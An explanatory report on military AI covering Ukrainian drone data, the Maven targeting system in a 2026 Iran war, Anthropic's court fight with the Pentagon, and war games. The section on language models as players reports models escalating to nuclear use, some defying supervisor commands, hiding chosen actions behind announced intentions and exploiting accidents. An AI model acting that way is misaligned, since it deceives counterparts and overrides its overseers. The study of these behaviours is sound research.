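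One source of training data is the Dataroom run by Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme. Brave1 said in June 2026 that more than 100 companies were using it to train AI to detect enemy drones, according to a post reproduced by Tom's Hardware. The footage shows airborne targets through thermal and ordinary cameras, by day and night and in all weather. It should be particularly useful for interceptors, but much less useful for telling a military truck from a civilian one.

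The terms of access matter because a trained network can keep much of the data's value after the footage is gone. If a company may keep the network and sell it abroad, Ukraine has in effect exported part of its combat experience. Ukraine may get better weapons in return, but it has less control over who benefits.

Kronshtadt developed Mushtra-E, a more closed system, for Russia. It lets a military unit retrain recognition software on footage from its own drones without sharing the footage or the software. This protects secrets and allows quick updates when the enemy changes its camouflage. However, each unit's software is then trained mainly on footage from that unit's drones, unless commanders link the systems, which Mushtra-E also allows.

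General-purpose AI may also speed up this work. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators were handing entire weapons workflows to AI agents. Large language models could therefore influence autonomous weapons by helping people write and test the software, even if the weapons themselves don't contain such models.

### How the lessons travel

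The US Army's CRINK Alliance Project reports that China, Iran and North Korea are studying how both sides use AI in the war, especially in drone swarms and reconnaissance. It found no evidence that North Korea had given Russia AI weapons, but thousands of North Korean soldiers have been able to observe the fighting directly.

According to the US Army's report, any advantage from AI is likely to be brief because opponents quickly copy software, sensors and countermeasures. The spread of the Jetson Orin supports this prediction for hardware. The Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says it can't trace every unit that passes through resellers. Combat data and experienced developers are harder to obtain than the hardware.

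In February 2026 Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Poland made a plan for joint defence against drones. Jamming will remain useful against piloted drones, but such a defence also needs interceptors, guns or other ways to destroy drones like the V2U, which have no link to cut.

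## Maven and AI target selection in the Iran war

The best-known use of AI in the 2026 war against Iran was to help people choose targets. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, recommends targets but does not fire on them. A person's share of the decision depends on how carefully they check each recommendation.

### From unwatched drone footage to a permanent programme

By 2017 the US military was collecting more drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts could study. Jack Shanahan, a general with a background in defence intelligence, helped create Project Maven that year to bring in commercial AI to process the images. He told The New York Times that no military laboratory could have produced a solution in less than a couple of years. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a civilian example of the problem from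 2022. One analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images from the satellites of one company, Maxar, so keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts.

Google was an early partner in Maven. When word of the project spread inside the company, employees protested that Google should not help identify targets for drone strikes, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over in 2019.

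Project Maven now includes several kinds of AI, such as programs that recognise vehicles in video. The Maven Smart System combines their results with other intelligence on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, CSIS estimates that it has since reached about 80,000.

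On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own line in the Pentagon's budget. Every US regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which links sensors and weapons.

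Feinberg justified the decision by citing Maven's importance to a larger plan to connect all the armed services' sensors, commanders and weapons. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that the Pentagon lacked a framework for this plan and was not tracking its progress towards concrete goals.

### The March 2026 demonstration

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presented the system at a Palantir conference soon after the war began. In a satellite view, an officer clicked on a row of white trucks parked outside a warehouse. Within seconds the software suggested a weapon, calculated the fuel and ammunition needed, weighed the cost and produced a strike plan.

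This table combines the Times's account with CSIS's description of how the system works in the Pentagon's public demonstrations.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Can mark objects in the satellite view | Whether to attack the trucks | One click to select them |
| Weapon | Suggests a weapon and estimates fuel, ammunition and cost | Whether to accept the suggestion or choose another weapon | Seconds for the software, none for the person |
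| Strike | Produces a plan | Whether to order the attack | Seconds for the software, none for the person |
| Result | Shows new images of the target | Whether the attack worked | None |

Stanley described the human part as "left click, right click, left click". An officer can enter a decision that quickly, but making it could take seconds or days. White trucks outside a warehouse, for example, could belong to an army or a grocery company, and someone has to find out which before selecting them.

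Much of the time saved had been spent on clerical work. *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven* quotes Stanley as saying that the process once "literally took hours" because people had to move information between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

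By Cukor's figures, an analyst who spent 100 minutes on a target had only three minutes to think about it. If software gathered all the information, the analyst could finish in three minutes with the same time to think, or study the target for 30 minutes and still work more than three times as fast as before. A commander who uses Maven therefore has to choose how much of the saved time to spend on extra targets and how much on better checks.

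Palantir is also reducing the number of steps that need a person. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company can automate parts of its platform until an operator only has to approve the target, after which the system passes the order to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target and sent on the targeting information with a phone or tablet. This would keep a human in the loop, but their only decision would be whether to approve the target.

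### What the system did in Iran

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS. The Times reports that the system helped generate thousands of targets in the opening weeks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, attributed the pace partly to "advanced A.I. tools". Stanley said in court filings that became public in June that Maven had supported attacks on 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions within 96 hours.

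A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer, because many people can review targets at the same time. If 20 people were on duty around the clock, they could have spent an average of 29 minutes on each target. Planners can also prepare targets long before a war and attack them all on the first day. The military has said that people make the final decisions, Fox News reported, but it has not published how long those decisions took or how often people rejected a recommendation.

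CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, predicts that people will remember Iran as the first large combat operation that AI really drove. He was describing his own company's product during the war. The number of targets also does not show how much of the increase came from Maven and how much came from more aircraft, more missiles or earlier planning.

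Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, told the Times that claims about Maven's abilities might be overstated. "It's not rocket science," she said. In earlier research on exercises in 2023 and 2024, she found that an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

The two opinions are compatible, because software that puts scattered information on one screen can save a great deal of labour without being technically remarkable. Unremarkable software would also be easier to copy, and China is already seeking similar targeting software. But an exercise is an easier test than a war, because the organisers know which targets are real.

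A count of targets is also a poor measure of success. It does not show how many were the right ones or whether destroying them brought the United States closer to its aims.

### What Claude did

Maven uses separate computer-vision programs to find objects in images, so Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, probably did not find the trucks and launchers. According to CSIS, language models let analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English. They can also summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and propose courses of action.

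An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Targeting would be 50 times faster if both figures were right and the gains multiplied, but the official gave no public data to support the estimate.

It is therefore unclear whether Claude ranked targets in the Iran war or mainly searched reports and drafted text. Anthropic can't tell, because it has no access to military users' questions. Stanley also said in court filings that Maven used a government version of Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's xAI, during operations against Iran. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that the department had relied on a single model.

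### The strike on a school

A strike early in the war hit an Iranian elementary school. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, an opinion article, says nobody will confirm whether Maven was involved and takes this silence as a sign that it was. The silence is weak evidence because armed forces often refuse to explain how they chose a target, whether or not they used AI.

To establish Maven's role, investigators would need to know whether a person or a program first marked the building, how old the intelligence was, and what the person who approved the strike saw. The remedy would depend on the cause. If a database still listed a school as a military building, better recognition software would not fix the error, and a better database would help only if someone had time to read it.

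### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much. People may accept a recommendation despite evidence against it, or overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. The better a system usually performs, the less reason people see to check it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft as incoming missiles, and its crews had very little time to question the identification.

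In a more recent trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with about 85 percent for those who received sound advice. All of them had taken a course on using AI, and they were free to ignore the chatbot. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient differs from choosing a target, but the results suggest that neither training nor the freedom to disagree fully protects people from bad advice.

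Experience with AI may help more. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 people in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a person or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. This tendency to overtrust levelled off among those who knew a lot. If Maven's user base really doubles every six months, at least half its users have less than six months' experience with it.

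Automation bias can cancel out much of the benefit of better software. This table gives an invented example with 1,000 recommendations, in which reviewers catch some of the wrong ones before a strike.

| | Older software, careful review | Better software, careful review | Better software, hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
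| Strikes on wrong targets | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The better software makes a fifth as many errors, but if reviewers start to trust it, strikes on wrong targets fall by only a fifth. If the military also used the time saved to attack ten times as many targets, the number of such strikes, in the last column, would rise to 80.

An army could measure how well its officers review AI target recommendations by inserting known errors during exercises and counting how many they catch. It could also record how long they look at each target and how often they reject one. The approval rate alone is not enough, because an officer who approves everything might have excellent software or might not be reviewing the targets at all.

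### The limits Anthropic wanted

Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute and quotes many of both sides' documents.

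In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

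Amodei presented the limits as advice from people who knew how the models fail, not as a judgement on how the military should fight. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Sufficiently reliable models would remove the technical objection but might not remove the objection of principle, so the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that better technology would end the disagreement.

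Officials say a person approved each target, so neither limit seems to have ruled out Maven's use in Iran. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The dispute was mostly about what the Pentagon might do later.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's main accusation, made in a post on 27 February, was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In this view, elected leaders and the law already limit what the military may do, and a supplier should not add its own limits.

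In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael made the more practical argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that its terms went beyond the law. He also objected that Anthropic had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

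If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because an officer in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Anthropic may have meant the exceptions as a concession, but they would have involved the company in military decisions in a way that a fixed rule would not.

The claim about sabotage was weaker. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut it. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

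The remaining issue was trust. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press during private negotiations. In court, the government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei told employees that many statements by the Pentagon and OpenAI about their own agreement were lies. The memo shows how bad relations had become, but the record contains no evidence that officials had seen it when they made their decision.

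### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security while the second implies that national security depends on it.

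Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower and barred it from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems. That day Michael sent Amodei new draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

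The Pentagon was still using Claude in Maven in the opening weeks of the war, after it had designated the model a risk. This casts some doubt on the claim of urgent danger, although the Pentagon may have judged that removing Claude suddenly during a war would be more dangerous.

### Two courts and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Lawfare explained. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

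| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A law on sabotage of defence systems, from a 2010 proposal | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

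In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic fitted this description. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

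The Washington court gave the government more latitude from the start. It refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

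In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The central legal disagreement is whether a company must have hostile intent before the government can call it a supply-chain risk. In a petition for rehearing on 13 October, Anthropic argued that without such a requirement, the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

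Seventeen former officials supported the petition, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They called the Pentagon's security rationale a pretext, noting that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before preparing a formal justification. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports their warning that the decision sets the rule for every defence contractor, because no other court can review designations under the 2018 law.

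The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, thinks Lin gave too little weight to what the military needs from a critical supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to end a contract, but less clearly a reason to label the supplier a security risk, which can also lose it business with other contractors.

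On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced whether it would.

A victory for Anthropic would not by itself return Claude to Maven. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved all of its Maven work, and about 90 percent of its classified AI work overall, to other models months earlier. He did not say whether the new models made fewer mistakes, but he told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

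## The 2020 RAND war game and escalation by machines

Autonomous weapons could intensify a conflict through actions whose effect nobody intended, which strategists call inadvertent escalation. The New York Times illustrated this danger with a war game from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works with the US military. The researchers ran only one game, and its autonomous weapons were imaginary, so people had to decide how the machines would behave.

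### How the game unfolded

The game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

According to Junichi Fukuda's account of the game for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had mostly crewed ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept most decisions with people and sent uncrewed craft forward. But during a joint exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, they set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. RAND found that players used such settings to signal resolve.

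A Chinese AI system later ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was lost. When the United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.

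China retaliated with a large missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus. The allies suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended, but the US side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

Before the game, Wong and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. She said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

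Speed plays little visible part in Fukuda's account. The AI system's order to the destroyer confused the Americans, and attacks on uncrewed craft seemed low-risk until they led to an attack on a crewed one. But people appear to have made the most dangerous decisions, including the one to sink the submarine.

### The North Korean missile launch

The episode the Times chose is a clearer example of speed. North Korea launched a missile, and a system operated by the United States and Japan unexpectedly counterattacked on its own.

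The newspaper does not report where the North Korean missile was heading, what the counterattack hit or what North Korea did next. Fukuda does not mention the episode. The episode therefore shows that the game produced an automatic response that surprised people, but not how large a conflict would have followed. The word "counterattack" suggests that the system did more than shoot down the incoming missile, which a missile defence would do routinely.

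### What one game can show

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals governments send each other in a crisis, especially signals that they want to calm it. For example, a government might order a ship to turn back as a peace offer, but software that tracks ships may record only a change of course.

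The report says crewed weapons may also deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. According to Fukuda's explanation of its reasoning, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines take the losses, and most likely when machines decide and people take the losses. The allies' approach resembled the first arrangement, and China's resembled the second. But the allies' restraint let China decide when to escalate, so a government might reject the safer arrangement for fear of losing the initiative.

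RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. Fukuda also warns that results depend on who is playing. A different Chinese team might have ended the blockade after its first failure, and a different game designer might have imagined less unusual software. The game is good evidence that a plausible series of decisions can lead to unwanted escalation, but it can't show how often this would happen.

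A series of games can show more than a single game. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The organisers ran the games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI. With enough games, this design can separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the players' temperaments.

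### How automatic replies could widen a conflict

The North Korean episode can be extended into an invented example with four steps.

1. During a crisis, North Korea launches a missile without warning. It is a test, but at first it looks the same on radar as an attack.
2. An allied system has orders to strike the launcher if it detects an attack. It fires before officials in Washington and Tokyo have finished their first phone call.
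3. North Korean commanders see missiles approaching. They can't tell whether a president ordered the strike or a program malfunctioned. An American apology might not help, because a real attacker could also apologise to delay the response.
4. North Korea's own automatic launchers fire at allied ships and kill sailors. Officials in Washington now have to respond to a real attack, even if they know that their own system made the first mistake.

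A person could stop this sequence before the second or fourth step only if the system waits for approval, and each government has a reason not to let it wait. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argue that autonomous weapons would let their users fight faster, and that fear of losing quickly could push the slower side towards nuclear weapons.

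They also argue that autonomy could sometimes give leaders more time. For instance, more resilient communications would make it harder for an enemy to cut leaders off from their nuclear forces. Leaders who trust those links have less reason to act early for fear of losing contact.

Automatic replies can also occur in cyber conflict. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites MonsterMind, which the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks by itself, according to a 2014 leak. Blocking an attack is fairly safe, but a system that also struck back could hit the wrong country, since attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers.

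### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Petrov doubted the warning, partly because a real American attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engine flames.

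A system that responded automatically to Oko's reports would have treated the alarm as real unless its designers had anticipated Petrov's reasons for doubt. Petrov used knowledge of American strategy that was not in the satellite data, which shows the value of an independent check. But he did not control any missiles, and Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch if he had reported an attack, so the incident does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

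Petrov also had minutes to decide, because a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. A ship's crew may have only about a minute to respond to a missile flying just above the waves, which is why navies automated their close-in guns.

People can also make the wrong decision. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that, three weeks before the alarm, Soviet commanders decided to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

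### How rare errors add up

Even a very reliable system will make mistakes if it handles enough alerts. Suppose a system receives 100 alerts a day and responds wrongly to one in 10,000. It will handle 36,500 alerts in a year, so the chance of at least one wrong response is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^36,500 ≈ 0.97, or 97 percent.

If a person reviews each response and stops 99 percent of errors, the chance falls to about 4 percent. The table also includes two less careful reviewers, one of whom stops only 20 percent of errors, like the hurried reviewers in the earlier example about targeting software.

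| Errors that review stops | Average wrong responses a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 97% |
| 20% | 2.92 | 95% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 4% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one cause can produce several, as it did in 1983. If errors always came in groups of five, the system would average the same number a year, but the chance of any errors in a given year would be only about 52 percent. Each group would be more dangerous than a single error, because five missiles look more like an attack than one. A reviewer who believed the first false report might also believe the other four.

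The error rate would probably change in a crisis too. Both sides would move more forces and jam more radars, so there would be more alerts and more of them would be ambiguous. Reviewers would have less time for each alert.

The result also does not measure the chance of a war. An interceptor fired at empty sky wastes a missile, and a mistaken strike leads to a wider conflict only if the other side retaliates.

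### Language models as players

Since 2024 researchers have also studied escalation by letting large language models play national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two earlier studies. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models and found that all tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare, but most of the models showed violent or nuclear escalation. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in simulated settings and found that some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

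The most detailed study so far is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model could see the other's choice until both had chosen.

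In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use against military forces. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. The table shows how far each model escalated. The wins exclude games a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
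|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which they did in about 7 percent of their choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions.

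GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have made the model look much more restrained than it was. Payne suggests that training gave the model a strong but not absolute reluctance to escalate, though he acknowledges that this is impossible to prove from outside OpenAI.

### Accidents in the simulated crises

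Payne's game also included the kind of confusion in the third step of the North Korean example. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally being more severe than the model had chosen. That model was told about the accident, but its opponent was shown only the result.

Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks. In one, the model had chosen a final nuclear warning. In the other, it had chosen a larger campaign of nuclear strikes but described them as limited to military targets in the disputed area. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

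The models sometimes tried to benefit from their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, which could be useful. A real government might also try to exploit an accident instead of admitting it, and its opponent would then be even less likely to learn the truth.

### Why the models escalated

Payne's rules may explain part of the result. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, so a model that made a concession would usually lose territory. A large enough lead won the game outright, and every game ended with a winner. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under the same rules without either side using a nuclear weapon.

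Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found further evidence that the aim of a game affects escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. The players avoided war when they could set their own aims, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

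League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so League and Dawson can't say which difference mattered. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario. This would be a better test than repeating Payne's tournament, because running a biased model a thousand times measures the bias more precisely but doesn't explain it.

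*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Language models learn from published writing, and much of the writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve. Governments also tend to exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat has to be believable to deter anyone. Their private doubts are less likely to reach a model's training data.

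Comparisons between AI and people have produced mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. But in a game about Taiwan described in NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

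The evidence therefore does not show that language models always escalate. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding, and newer versions have since replaced all three models.

### From simulated leaders to real armies

Panda and Reddie mainly object that games played only by language models provide data about those models, not about human leaders. A model does not fear death or have to persuade a cabinet. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let such models make nuclear decisions, and is more concerned about their growing role in analysis and advice.

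Payne's games are also weak evidence about the speed of weapons, because moves took effect only after both models had chosen, so neither could gain by acting faster. The RAND game was about machines that act before people can intervene. Payne's results are more relevant to software such as Maven, in which language models can propose courses of action to an officer. If the proposals tend to involve force, an officer who usually accepts them will tend to use it.

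A similar bias could affect training. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI system that plays a hostile state in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. If such an opponent escalates more readily than a real government would, officers who practise against it might learn to expect attacks that are unlikely to come.

### Uncrewed losses and supervised defences

Uncrewed weapons could also make escalation less likely, because a government that loses a machine has no deaths to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone.

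The RAND game suggests that if both sides expect a mild response to attacks on drones, they may attack them more often. In the game, China's attacks on uncrewed craft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine within a few moves. Collisions could lead to similar escalation without any attack. After a game with expert players, the Center for a New American Security urged Washington to take the lead on rules for avoiding collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft, Breaking Defense (2024) reported.

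Armed forces also have decades of experience with automatic defences that people supervise. Fukuda considers the risk of escalation relatively low when a person can intervene, although a defence might still mistake a civilian aircraft for a threat. Patriot batteries made this kind of error in 2003, when they shot down two allied aircraft. RAND recommends studying past accidents to learn how more advanced systems might fail.

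This experience is less reassuring about weapons that strike back, because a missile fired at a suspected launcher lands on another country's territory, while a ship's gun that fires at a false target usually hits nothing. RAND wants planners to assess, before new weapons enter service, whether they could cause escalation. An interceptor that destroys only incoming missiles should do much better in that assessment than one linked to launchers that return fire.

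## The comparison with nuclear weapons

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told The New York Times in February 2026 that the United States, China and Russia were all building AI weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". He was explaining how the weapons might keep the peace. The newspaper's headline, "Mutually Automated Destruction", almost reverses the phrase's meaning by suggesting that machines might carry out the destruction by themselves.

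It is unclear whether the Times coined the phrase, but similar plays on "mutually assured destruction" are much older. *MAD in Cyberspace* (Schneier, 2013) shared a talk by Rod Beckstrom about "mutually assured disruption" and "mutually assured dependence". The Strategy Bridge's *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare* (2021) applied the original term to robots. It warned that machines might obey their programmers too well and destroy one another and their creators, and proposed making the machines fear their own annihilation.

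The Times also wrote that the buildup "has been compared" to the dawn of the nuclear age, without saying who made the comparison. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States had a large nuclear advantage and tried to keep it. Fujimoto and Benz date mutually assured destruction, the phrase Luckey used, to the early 1960s, when much of that advantage had disappeared. A comparison with the 1940s therefore implies an unstable race for the lead, while mutually assured destruction implies a standoff that neither side would gain by breaking.

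### Why nuclear deterrence may work

A government can deter an attacker by convincing it that an attack would probably fail, which strategists call denial, or that the consequences would be unacceptable, which they call punishment. Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on punishment, because no existing defence can reliably stop a large missile attack.

The threat of punishment works only if enough weapons survive a surprise attack. If an enemy destroyed 90 percent of a country's 1,000 warheads, the country would still have 100 left to retaliate with. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people, so 100 such bombs on similar cities would kill about 14 million, and many modern warheads are far more powerful. The enemy would have to destroy 99.9 percent of the warheads to leave only one. Countries make their missiles harder to destroy by putting them on submarines and on trucks that keep moving.

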